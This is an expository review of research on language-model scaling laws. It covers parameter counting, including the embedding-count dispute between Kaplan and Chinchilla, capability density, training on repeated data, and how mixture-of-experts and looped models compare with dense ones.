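*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) tested how well parameter and token counts predict the benchmark scores of 92 open language models from 2019 to 2024, ranging from 11 million to 110 billion parameters. It excluded mixture-of-experts models and models trained further after the initial stage. For each of 12 benchmarks, one statistical model predicted scores from the two counts alone, and another also used details of the architecture and training data. The second predicted better on every benchmark, by a relative 3% to 28%.

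Size and data predicted performance much better on some benchmarks than on others. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, performance first fell and then rose with scale. HumanEval, a programming test, had many outliers. The composition of the training data explained part of the difference. A share of 15% to 25% computer code seemed to be the best compromise between language and programming tasks, and models trained on more web text tended to be less truthful. These are associations, because Liu and colleagues compared existing models and did not run controlled experiments. Developers who choose their data carefully may also do other things that improve performance.

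Studies from 2026 also find that larger models tend to score higher, with many exceptions. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested whether 41 open-weight models could keep track of a character's mistaken belief in a story. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an increase in accuracy of about 8 percentage points. The analysis also considered the number of training tokens and whether the developer had trained the model to follow instructions, but only size was a statistically significant predictor. Together, the three factors accounted for only 44% of the variation in accuracy. The best model, OLMo 2 13B, was less than half the size of OLMo 2 32B from the same series.

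The correlation was stronger in *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions from Japanese financial certification exams. Across nine open-weight models, score and total parameter count had a correlation of 0.82, so size could account for about two thirds of the variation in scores. With only nine models, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.34 to 0.96 if they are treated as independent, and the true uncertainty is greater because several belong to one series, Kimi. The subject also favours large models, since most errors came from missing knowledge.

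Individual models on the same benchmark can depart from the trend. Kimi K3's developer trained it further to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 3.5 points higher with the same 2.8 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat three models with around a trillion parameters or more, despite having about half as many. Given the overall correlation, a model ten times larger than another will probably score higher, but size gives little help in choosing between two models from different developers when one is twice as large as the other.

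### The densing law

A model's release date also matters, because developers have learned to get higher scores from fewer parameters. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how fast this happens. They defined a model's capability density as the number of parameters a model from a fixed reference family would need to match its score, divided by its own parameter count. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

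Few reference models of the right size exist, so the team estimated the equivalent size in two steps:

1. They trained six small models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. From these they fitted a formula for how the loss on benchmark answers depends on parameters and data.
2. They fitted an S-shaped curve from that loss to the benchmark score. The six small models mostly scored at chance level, so this step used larger, better-trained models.

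To find a model's density, they start from its score, read the corresponding loss off the curve, and solve the formula for the number of parameters that would give this loss after training on 1 trillion tokens.

Xiao and colleagues applied the method to 29 open base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, from 2024, reached about 3. The highest density at any given date doubled roughly every 95 days. A later version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. It covered 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and found a doubling time of about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

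The team calls this trend the densing law. Over those 26 months, it compounds to a factor of about 170. Taken literally, the law implies that a model with about 40 million parameters at the end of the period could match the best 7-billion-parameter model from the start. But the law is fitted to the best ratio at each date, whatever the size of the model that achieved it, so it doesn't show that such a small model exists. In a less dramatic example from the team, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, performed about as well as Mistral-7B from four months earlier with 35% of the parameters.

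Density can rise without better algorithms, because the calculation fixes the reference model's training data at 1 trillion tokens, while developers were training the models under comparison on more and more data. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the increase to larger and better datasets. As a rough estimate of the effect of more data, the 2024 Chinchilla fit predicts the same loss for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens as for one with about 23 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion. The smaller model would have a density of 2.9 with no change in the algorithm or the quality of the data. Training it would also take about five times as much compute, so part of what looks like efficiency comes from using more training compute.

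The measurements have other weaknesses. The largest reference model has less than a billion parameters, so equivalent sizes in the tens of billions are extrapolations. Density also depends on the choice of benchmarks, and seeing test questions during training inflates a model's score and therefore its density. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The trend also does not extend to every ability. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found no significant improvement over time in how many obscure facts a model of a given size could recall.

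Other evidence also suggests that size requirements have fallen, though it doesn't confirm the rate. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* lists scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, for models that can run on one type of laptop. Gemma 4 26B scores 31, while the older GLM-4.5-Air scores 23. Compressed to about four bits per parameter, Gemma takes up 14 gigabytes and GLM takes up 57, so GLM has roughly four times as many parameters despite its lower score. The best score on that laptop rose from 10 to 47 in two years. Anyone using parameter count to predict performance over such a period would have to compare models released within a few months of each other or correct for the release date, and that correction is uncertain.

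### When the data runs out

Chinchilla's formula assumes that developers can always obtain more text. But the supply of human-written text is growing more slowly than compute, so developers increasingly train on the same text for several passes, called epochs. Repetition changes the relationship between size and performance, because a large model can begin to memorise its training examples and do worse on new text, which is called overfitting.

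In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on repeated text and compared each run with one of the same length on fresh text. The extra loss from repetition was almost proportional to (R − 1) × N / U, where R is the number of epochs, N is the number of parameters and U is the number of different tokens in the dataset. For a given dataset and number of epochs, doubling the number of parameters slightly more than doubled the extra loss. In separate experiments with 1 billion different tokens, loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters and after only 4 for one with 2 billion.

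For a fixed dataset, their fit predicts that extra compute is best divided between a larger model and more epochs, but only up to a point. With 500 million unique tokens, the predicted loss is lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. With 1 billion, it is lowest at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs. Using more compute than this raises the predicted loss, however the compute is divided.

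A group at the company Q Labs reached the opposite conclusion about the limit. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) summarises a paper led by Baron in which the best parameter count for a fixed dataset keeps growing with compute. Two changes to the training recipe probably explain most of the difference from the result of Chai and Xiong, who kept one recipe throughout. First, the Q Labs group adjusted weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorisation. They found that larger models and more epochs need much more weight decay. Second, they used ensembles, which average the predictions of several models. Their formula keeps Chinchilla's three terms, adds a penalty for overfitting and subtracts a gain from ensembling.

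The group trained Transformers on several fixed datasets, varied the model size and the number of epochs, and found the best learning rate and weight decay for each combination. They fitted rules for choosing these settings, then tested the rules at 16 times the compute of the runs used in the fit. The resulting losses were within 0.01 of the best they could find. This is good evidence that earlier recipes made large models look worse than they needed to be on repeated data, at least at the scales tested, but that claim is narrower than the one the title suggests.

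The figure of a quadrillion parameters comes from extending the formula to 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ operations, about 170,000 times the compute used for Gopher. At that scale the formula recommends a total of about 1.75 quadrillion parameters across all members of an ensemble, roughly 7,000 times the 250 billion given by Chinchilla's ratio. One of the group's published fits for weight decay used 50 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of the data in the extrapolation. The formula has five terms with separately fitted exponents, and small errors in any of them could greatly change the recommended size when extrapolated this far.

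## Deciding which parameters to include

The 2020 and 2022 scaling studies gave developers different advice, partly because they counted parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out embedding parameters, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. The two counts are almost the same for a large language model but can differ by a factor of five or more for a small one. Researchers usually fit scaling laws to small models because large ones cost too much to train repeatedly.

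### Two exponents

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues estimated C^0.50. Since C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the best amount of data grows as C^0.27 and C^0.50 respectively.

With ten times the compute, a developer who follows the first result makes the model more than five times as large, while one who follows the second uses 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much data. With a thousand times the compute, the first developer's model becomes 155 times as large and the second's 32 times as large.

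Kaplan and colleagues left out embedding parameters because this made the results more consistent across networks of different depths, according to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024).

### Deriving one result from the other

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, assumed that the Chinchilla law was correct and worked out what a team would find if it used Kaplan's count on models of Kaplan's sizes. They started by relating the two counts, with N as the number of non-embedding parameters:

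N_total = N + ωN^(1/3)

The cube root arises because developers usually increase a Transformer's depth and width together. The layers hold about 12 × depth × width² parameters, so N grows with the cube of the width. The embedding table grows only in proportion to the width, and therefore to the cube root of N. The constant ω depends on the vocabulary size and the ratio of width to depth. Pearce and Song fitted the relation to the Chinchilla models, which have a vocabulary of about 32,000, and got ω = 47,491. They also let the exponent vary and got 0.34, close to one third.

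The relation gives these counts:

| Non-embedding parameters | Embedding parameters | Total | Embedding share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.7 million | 5.7 million | 83% |
| 10 million | 10.2 million | 20.2 million | 51% |
| 100 million | 22 million | 122 million | 18% |
| 1 billion | 47 million | 1.05 billion | 5% |
| 70 billion | 196 million | 70.2 billion | 0.3% |

Kaplan's models covered the whole range over which the embedding share falls from nearly everything to almost nothing.

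Pearce and Song put this total into the Chinchilla formula for loss and measured compute as Kaplan did, as six times the non-embedding count times the number of tokens. They then solved for the N that minimises loss at each level of compute. The solution is not a power law. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues corrected, its local exponent is about 0.76 for the smallest models, rises to nearly 1 at around 2 million non-embedding parameters, and then falls towards 0.51.

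The exponent is high in the middle because adding non-embedding parameters becomes more effective as the model grows, so the best non-embedding count rises unusually fast over this range. In the Chinchilla formula, loss depends on the total parameter count. If a model has 1 million non-embedding parameters, adding 10% to them raises the total by only 4.4%, because the embedding table makes up most of the model and hardly grows. At 1 billion, the same 10% raises the total by 9.7%.

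Fitting a single power law to this curve gives an average of its local exponents. Pearce and Song simulated 20 models with 790 to 1.58 billion non-embedding parameters and fitted a power law to the results. The exponent was 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones, both close to Kaplan's 0.73. For total parameters, the same constants imply exponents of 0.46 and 0.51.

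The adjustment also explains most of a second disagreement, about how fast loss falls as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of 0.057, while the corrected Chinchilla constants imply 0.178. The two differ partly because Kaplan's formula has no term for the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. When the simulation used Kaplan's parameter count, model sizes and formula, the exponent was 0.066 to 0.069.

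These simulations apply the Chinchilla formula to models far smaller than any that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, so Pearce and Song also trained five small models, with 0.8 million to 4.6 million total parameters, on 262 million or 524 million tokens from a collection of books. In the same training runs, the best size grew as C^0.49 when they counted all parameters and as C^0.74 when they left out embeddings. Models this small consist mostly of their embedding tables, so the choice of count affects the result more here than it would for larger models.

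### Other causes of the gap

Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected a different cause, the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. They thought Kaplan's team should have matched the schedule to the length of each run. In the small experiment, the exponent stayed between 0.46 and 0.49 under different schedules, as long as each model had a well-chosen learning rate. Using one learning rate for all five models raised it to 0.58.

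Porian and colleagues studied the gap on a larger scale, with more than 900 training runs of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced Kaplan's setup on two collections of web text, then corrected its features one after another.

| Set-up | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Output layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
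| Warmup shortened as well | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Training settings tuned for each size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The exponents start above 0.73 because Kaplan's team originally measured 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 to correct for the batch size, the amount of text processed in each training step.

The output layer takes much more arithmetic than looking up a row of the embedding table, because it scores every item in the vocabulary. The output layer and embedding table shared their weights in Kaplan's models, which may be why the team left out the output layer's computation too. This understated the computation the models need by roughly 10% for the larger ones and 90% for the smallest.

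Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan's team set it at about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, so small models had to train on more text than they otherwise needed to get past it. This raised the optimal amount of data at low compute. As compute increased, the optimal amount of data therefore seemed to grow slowly and the optimal model size quickly.

Counting the output layer was the largest correction, but it closed less than half of the gap. Its share might differ if the corrections were made in a different order. The two studies therefore agree that the count mattered most, though Pearce and Song could nearly reproduce Kaplan's published 0.73 without the long warmup. Porian and colleagues got 0.717 when they used well-tuned settings but restored both the old count and the old warmup.

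### One set of runs, three counts

*Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (Saunders, Ren and He, 2026) isolates the effect of the counting rule in larger models than Pearce and Song's. The models have 58 million to 1.04 billion parameters in total, and their neurons pass on all-or-nothing pulses. Their separate vocabulary tables for input and output together hold 67% of the parameters in the smallest model and 15% in the largest. The researchers fitted scaling laws to the same training runs under three counting rules.

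| Parameters counted | Exponent for best size | Best tokens per parameter, lowest compute | Best tokens per parameter, highest compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither vocabulary table | 0.75 | 25.1 | 4.7 |
| Output table only | 0.62 | 9.2 | 4.1 |
| Both tables | 0.56 | 4.9 | 3.5 |

The three exponents span most of the range between Kaplan's and Chinchilla's. From the smallest model to the largest, the total parameter count grows 18-fold, while the count without the embedding tables grows 46-fold. The recommended ratio of tokens to parameters at the lowest compute also differs by a factor of five. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) likewise reproduced the gap in two-layer Transformers by including or excluding embeddings.

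*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) seems to contradict this. Lourie, Cho and colleagues compared six ways of counting parameters, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, and found that the choice made little difference. Careful tuning of the training settings mattered far more. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they could not see a scaling law, and they needed 256 for an accurate one.

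The two findings are compatible because they concern different things. Lourie and colleagues studied how well a law predicts loss, and a law can predict well under any of the counts if its user applies the same count throughout. The three fits by Saunders and colleagues were equally good even though their exponents differed. Problems arise when someone compares exponents from studies that used different counts, or puts a total count into a law fitted to non-embedding parameters.

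Researchers also disagree about which count is best. Pearce and Song recommend the total, arguing that embeddings store meaningful information about language. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, recommend leaving embeddings out. They fitted their own scaling formula to models with 0.2 billion to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters and used it to predict the loss of one with 25.1 billion. Both counts worked well within the fitted range, but the prediction for the larger model was more than four times as accurate without embeddings. This was one test of one formula, so it is modest evidence for a general rule. Lourie and colleagues counted the output table but not the input table, because that count corresponds most closely to the computation per token.

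### Testing Chinchilla with wrong counts

There is some doubt about the parameter counts even in the Chinchilla study, which set out to include every parameter. Its published table lists each model's parameter count alongside its width, depth and other settings. Schaeffer and colleagues applied the usual layer formulas to those settings and got counts 3.6% to 15.2% lower than the published ones for all 50 models. For the largest model, the table gives 16.2 billion parameters and the formulas give 15.0 billion. The formulas reproduce 44 of the 50 published counts if each layer is assumed to have five attention matrices instead of the usual four.

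The ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter holds under all three ways of counting parameters, and none of the five constants in the fitted law changed significantly. The ratio falls by about 1.2 for every tenfold increase in compute with the published counts and by about 0.6 with the usual formulas, which is slightly closer to the constant ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed.

Schaeffer and colleagues distorted the parameter counts in four ways and repeated the fit each time to find out how wrong the counts would have to be before the conclusions changed.

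Multiplying every parameter count by the same number left the exponent almost unchanged. If a researcher doubles every N in the Chinchilla formula's A/N^α term, multiplying A by 2^α gives exactly the same fit, with the same α. The best number of tokens per parameter falls by about half, from 20 to 10, because each real parameter now counts as two, but it still stays constant as compute grows. If every count is off by the same few percent, then, the ratio changes by a few percent and the exponent doesn't change.

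**Adding the same number to every count** did change the exponent. Adding 40 million parameters nearly doubles the count of the smallest Chinchilla model, which has 42 million, but adds less than 0.3% to the largest. This reduces the ratio between the largest and smallest counts from about 360 to about 180. The loss still falls by the same amount across this narrower range, so the fitted α is larger. Subtracting a fixed number widens the range and lowers α.

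As the adjustment went from subtracting about 40 million parameters to adding about 40 million, the full range tested, α rose from 0.20 to 0.48. The best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)), where β is the exponent for data. If β stays near 0.37, the best size grows as C^0.65 with the largest subtraction and as C^0.43 with the largest addition. Leaving out embeddings is similar to subtracting a fixed number of parameters, except that the number left out grows somewhat with the model.

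Schaeffer and colleagues made the percentage error in model size depend on the size itself. They raised each model's size, relative to the average, to a power s, which exaggerated or reduced the differences between models. With s = 2, a model 10 times the average size appears to be 100 times the average. The fitted α is the true value divided by s, so it halves. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the best size would then seem to grow as C^0.68 instead of C^0.51.

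Adding random errors mainly made the constants less certain and lowered α slightly. Only very large errors made α and A almost impossible to estimate.

### Reporting a count

Developers who publish a parameter count should say whether it includes the input embeddings, the output layer and any learned position values, and whether the input and output share one table. If they give both the total and the non-embedding count, readers can use scaling laws based on either one. If they give only one, a reader who knows the vocabulary size and the width can multiply them to get the size of each table, then add or subtract it to get the other count.

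Reporting both is useful outside language models too. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) gives total, embedding and non-embedding results for models trained on tabular data, because the models' size depends on how many categories each column contains. For example, a column of postcodes could require a large embedding table even in an otherwise simple model.

Whether to count the vocabulary tables rarely matters for a language model with tens of billions of parameters. In Llama 3 70B, they hold about 3% of the total. But larger vocabularies have made the choice matter for larger models than before. Pearce and Song's relation implies that a model with Chinchilla's proportions and Llama 3's two tables of about 128,000 items each would have half its parameters in those tables at roughly 230 million non-embedding parameters. With Chinchilla's vocabulary, this would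 happen at 10 million.

Anyone fitting a trend to several models should compare the likely percentage error in the parameter counts of the smallest and largest. If the two errors are similar, the exponent is probably about right even when both are fairly large. If they differ, as they do when someone omits the vocabulary tables, the fit needs repeating with the other count or without the smallest models.

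## Comparing models with different architectures

Two models with the same parameter count can do very different amounts of computation on each token. Unlike a dense model, a mixture-of-experts model uses only a small share of its parameters on each token, and a looped model uses some of its parameters several times. Researchers have therefore tried to work out how much a parameter in one design is worth in another.

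### Routing tokens to experts

A standard Transformer layer sends every token through the same feed-forward sublayer. A mixture-of-experts layer has many feed-forward networks in that position, the experts, and a small extra network, the router, that selects a few of them for each token. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, describe the usual procedure:

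1. The router multiplies the token's list of numbers by a weight matrix, which gives one score for each expert.
2. It keeps the k highest scores.
3. It converts these into weights that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the k exponentials.
4. The k selected experts process the token, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of their results.

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, and k is 2. The exponentials of the two highest scores are 7.39 and 2.72, so the first expert has a weight of 0.73 and the second 0.27. The other two experts do not process this token, though the router may select them for the next one. During training, developers add a penalty for uneven routing, because otherwise a few experts could receive most of the tokens and the rest would learn little. Many models also have a shared expert that processes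 every token.

The total parameter count includes every expert. The active count includes only the experts that process a given token, plus the parts that all tokens pass through, such as the attention sublayers. Adding experts without changing the number that process each token raises the total and leaves the active count almost unchanged. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, the same rate as for each parameter of a dense model.

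### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer of open-weight models, reports that its V4 Pro model has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones. The model has 61 layers and a width of 7,168. Each layer has one shared expert and 384 others, of which the router selects six per token. Inside each expert, the width is 3,072. If the experts have three matrices each, like the feed-forward sublayers of Llama 3, the counts are:

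- One expert: 3 × 7,168 × 3,072 = 66.1 million
- All the routed experts: 384 × 61 × 66.1 million = 1.55 trillion
- The experts that process one token: 7 × 61 × 66.1 million = 28.2 billion

The routed experts therefore hold about 97% of the model's parameters. The other 21 billion active parameters are outside the experts, mostly in the attention sublayers.

V4 Pro takes about 98 billion operations to process one token, while a dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would need 3.2 trillion, or 33 times as many. The same factor applies to training. The formula C ≈ 6ND works for a mixture-of-experts model only if N is the number of active parameters. With 33 trillion training tokens, this gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations for V4 Pro. Using the total parameter count would give 3.2 × 10²⁶.

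Even the active count leaves out some of the arithmetic. The comparisons between tokens in the attention sublayers have no parameters of their own but take more arithmetic as the text gets longer. V4 Pro has more active parameters than DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, which has 37 billion. But with a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs only 27% as many operations per token, because DeepSeek redesigned the attention sublayers to compress earlier text.

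The total count matters for memory because the computer has to keep every expert available. A single token uses one in 64 of the routed experts in each layer, but computers usually process many tokens together, and different tokens go to different experts. If routing were random, a batch of 100 tokens would use about 79% of the experts in each layer, according to a formula in *Inference economics of language models*.

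### The 2021 argument about weaker parameters

When Sevilla asked for parameter counts in 2021, a commenter on the forum said the list should also record what kind of parameters each system had. Two early mixture-of-experts models, GShard and Switch, were outliers on the chart, and the commenter argued that their parameters were "weaker" than those of a dense model such as GPT-3. The commenter suggested plotting computation instead, or perhaps training operations per parameter.

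One of the compilers asked whether the parameters were weaker because of lower numerical precision or sparsity. The commenter said it was sparsity. A Switch model might have 1.3 trillion parameters but use perhaps 20 billion of them on a given input, and the unused parameters can hardly contribute to the result. The commenter said the same of huge embedding tables, since any one input uses only a few of their rows. More speculatively, the commenter suggested that sparse models might rely more on memorisation and learn fewer of the deeper abstractions that a dense model can.

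Training operations per parameter (C/N) are a poor measure of this difference. For a dense model, C/N is about 6D, so it depends only on the amount of training data, D. For a sparse model, it is 6D multiplied by the share of parameters that are active. GPT-3, trained on 300 billion tokens, used about 1.8 trillion operations per parameter. DeepSeek V4 Pro used about 6.1 trillion, because its far larger training set outweighed the effect of its sparsity. On this measure, V4 Pro's parameters would look stronger than GPT-3's.

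GPT-3 performs about 2 operations per parameter for each token and V4 Pro about 0.06, so this ratio separates the two designs better. But it describes how much a parameter is used, which may differ from how much it improves the model. To measure that improvement, researchers have to train sparse and dense models and compare them.

### Converting sparse models to dense equivalents

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, made the first large attempt. They trained 168 models at DeepMind, including dense models of six sizes and sparse versions with 2 to 512 experts. They defined a sparse model's effective parameter count as the size of the dense model that would have the same loss, and fitted this law:

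log L = a log N + b log Ê + c log N log Ê + d

N is the active parameter count, and Ê is the number of experts, adjusted so that its effect levels off at high counts. For the best of three routing methods, a is −0.082, b is −0.108 and c is 0.009. Because a and b are negative, the loss falls as the model gains active parameters or experts. Because c is positive, adding experts helps less as N grows.

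With these coefficients, a model with 64 experts and 1 billion active parameters performs like a dense model with about 3 billion. At 10 billion active parameters the equivalent is about 21 billion, and at 100 billion it is about 145 billion. The benefit disappears at 937 billion active parameters for the best method and at about 85 billion for the other two.

Clark and colleagues cautioned that these figures held only for models trained on 130 billion tokens, as all of theirs were. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that for a given amount of compute, a sparse model does best with fewer active parameters and more training tokens than a dense one. Clark and colleagues had therefore put the sparse models at a disadvantage by training every model on the same number of tokens.

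*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) lets the amount of data vary. Its law, based on more than 280 training runs, keeps Chinchilla's three terms, but the rate at which loss falls with active parameters and with data depends on the number of experts. Under this law, the best dense model for 10²² operations has 18.8 billion parameters and is trained on 89 billion tokens, while the best model with 32 experts has 12.2 billion active parameters and is trained on 137 billion tokens. If developers adjust model size and data in this way, the law predicts that adding experts lowers the loss at every compute budget considered in the paper.

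Tian and colleagues instead compared how much compute sparse and dense models need to reach the same loss. They trained more than 300 models and found that the advantage of sparse models grew as the share of active parameters fell. It also grew with the compute budget, whereas Clark and colleagues had predicted that it would decline. To test their formula, they trained a sparse model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, on the same 1 trillion tokens. The final losses differed by less than 0.01, although the sparse model used less than a seventh of the compute.

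In this case, the equivalent dense model had about seven times the sparse model's active parameters and a third of its total. The ratios differ for DeepSeekMoE, an earlier model that Tian and colleagues describe as comparable to a 7-billion-parameter dense model. DeepSeekMoE has 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active, so the equivalent dense model has 2.5 times its active parameters and a little under half its total.

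The average also hides differences between tasks. In the test by Tian and colleagues, the sparse model averaged 45.5 across the benchmarks and the dense model averaged 44.0. But the sparse model was 16 points ahead on HumanEval-Plus, a programming test, and 12 points behind on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

With enough training, a sparse model can outperform a dense model of the same total size, rather than only matching one between its active and total sizes as in these examples. Ludziejewski and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a model with E experts, for E up to eight, will outperform a compute-optimal dense model of the same total size if it trains on E times as many tokens. For example, a model with 1.1 billion total parameters and four experts, trained on 32 billion tokens, should beat a dense model of the same size trained on 8 billion. The sparse model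 also needs 61% fewer operations per token.

*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) removed the advantage of extra data by comparing sparse and dense models with the same total parameters, training compute and amount of unique text, at about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. Because the sparse models needed less computation per token, they could go through the same text more times with the same compute. The best sparse models, with about 20% of their parameters active, outperformed the dense models at both sizes.

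This result depends on how much useful information a model can get from repeated text. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compares dense and sparse models with equal numbers of active parameters, including a group with 82 million active and up to 765 million in total. It finds that the sparser models overfit more to repeated data. So no fixed ratio converts sparse parameters to dense ones. A dense equivalent applies only to a particular design, amount of data and compute budget, and anyone quoting one should give all three.

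### Total and active counts as predictors

For loss, the total count is usually the better single predictor. Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026), in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on a fixed number of tokens. Total size accounted for 93% of the variation in loss and active size for 64%. Total size and sparsity together accounted for 98%. Here, sparsity means the number of experts divided by the number each token uses. Their fitted law is:

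L ∝ N_total^(−0.052) × E^0.023 × k^(−0.018)

E is the number of experts and k is the number that process each token. Doubling the size of the whole model, with E and k fixed, reduces the loss by 3.5%. Doubling the total parameter count by doubling the number of experts, which leaves the active size almost unchanged, reduces it by 2.0%. In these models, parameters added as extra experts therefore give a little over half the improvement of parameters added throughout the model, while adding almost no arithmetic. That is much more than the share of the time they are active would suggest.

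The two percentages from Liew and colleagues partly reflect the designs they chose to train. If all the models had 64 experts and used four per token, their total and active counts would rise together, and either count would predict about equally well. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) includes both counts in its law, along with the amount of data, the number of active experts and the share of them that process every token. It puts the best number of active experts for typical designs at around seven, which is how many DeepSeek V4 Pro uses, counting the shared expert.

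Total and active parameter counts can also move in opposite directions. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) found that increasing sparsity at fixed training compute raised the best total size, lowered the best active size and reduced the loss. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) finds the same pattern at five compute budgets. In such a series, models with fewer active parameters perform better, so a fall in the active count does not mean that models have become worse. However, Abnar and colleagues found that when memory limits the total size, increasing sparsity helps only up to a point.

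Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and total and active parameter counts matter differently for different abilities. Abnar and colleagues found that among models with equal loss, sparsity made no difference to scores on tests of world knowledge or common sense, but sparser models did worse on reading comprehension. They suggested this might be because sparser models do less computation per token. Consistent with this, prompts that had models write out intermediate steps, which adds computation, helped sparse models more than dense models with similar active parameter counts.

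Nakamura and colleagues tested this more directly by training models with 8 to 256 experts on 125 billion tokens and varying the number of experts each token used. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, performance kept improving as they added experts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it improved and then got worse, even though the training loss was still falling. Performance peaked higher in models with more active parameters. Neither further training with rewards for correct answers nor extra computation when answering removed the pattern.

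Mathematical performance peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters for 125 billion tokens. This ratio is close to Chinchilla's, but it describes test performance and uses the total parameter count of a sparse model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, trained on 33 trillion tokens, has a similar ratio of about 21.

DeepSeek's own base models show how uneven the effect of size can be:

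| | V3.2 | V4 Flash | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| SimpleQA Verified (facts) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| FACTS Parametric (facts) | 27.1 | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.1 | 90.8 | 92.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.5 |

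V4 Flash and V4 Pro were trained on nearly the same amount of data. The larger model, V4 Pro, scores almost twice as high on the two tests of factual knowledge, but only slightly higher on school mathematics and reasoning, where both models score near 90. The models differ in both total and active parameters, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two counts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that total parameter count predicted factual recall better than active count did in a set of 41 sparse models. V4 Flash also beats the older V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks with less than half the parameters on either count, so neither count accounts for differences in training methods and data.

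### Models that reuse parameters

A model can also use the same parameters several times on each token. ALBERT, a 2020 language model, shared weights between its layers. According to the survey *Looped Transformers* (2026), its developers tried sharing the attention weights, the feed-forward weights or both. In the encoder of the large 2017 Transformer, sharing both across all six layers would reduce the number of these weights from 75.5 million to 12.6 million. The amount of arithmetic would stay the same, because each token would still go through six layers.

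Looped language models apply this idea to a block of layers, which they run several times before producing the next token. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured what the repetition adds. All their models did 20 layers' worth of computation. In the looped ones, two ordinary layers came before the loop and two after it, and the 16 in between were eight layers run twice, four layers run four times or two layers run eight times. After 116 training runs, they fitted this law:

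L = E + A/(N_once + r^φ × N_rec)^α + B/D^β

N_once is the number of parameters outside the loop, N_rec is the number inside it, and r is the number of times the loop runs. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks, and if φ were 0, the repetition would add nothing. The estimate of φ was 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.53. A block that runs four times therefore counts as about 1.9 times its size, and one that runs eight times as about 2.6 times.

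By this estimate, a model with 410 million parameters and four loops performs as well as an ordinary model with 580 million. But training it takes as much compute as training an ordinary model with 1 billion. When trained with equal compute, the looped models always had a higher loss than the ordinary ones, by 0.03 to 0.06 with two loops and 0.09 to 0.12 with eight.

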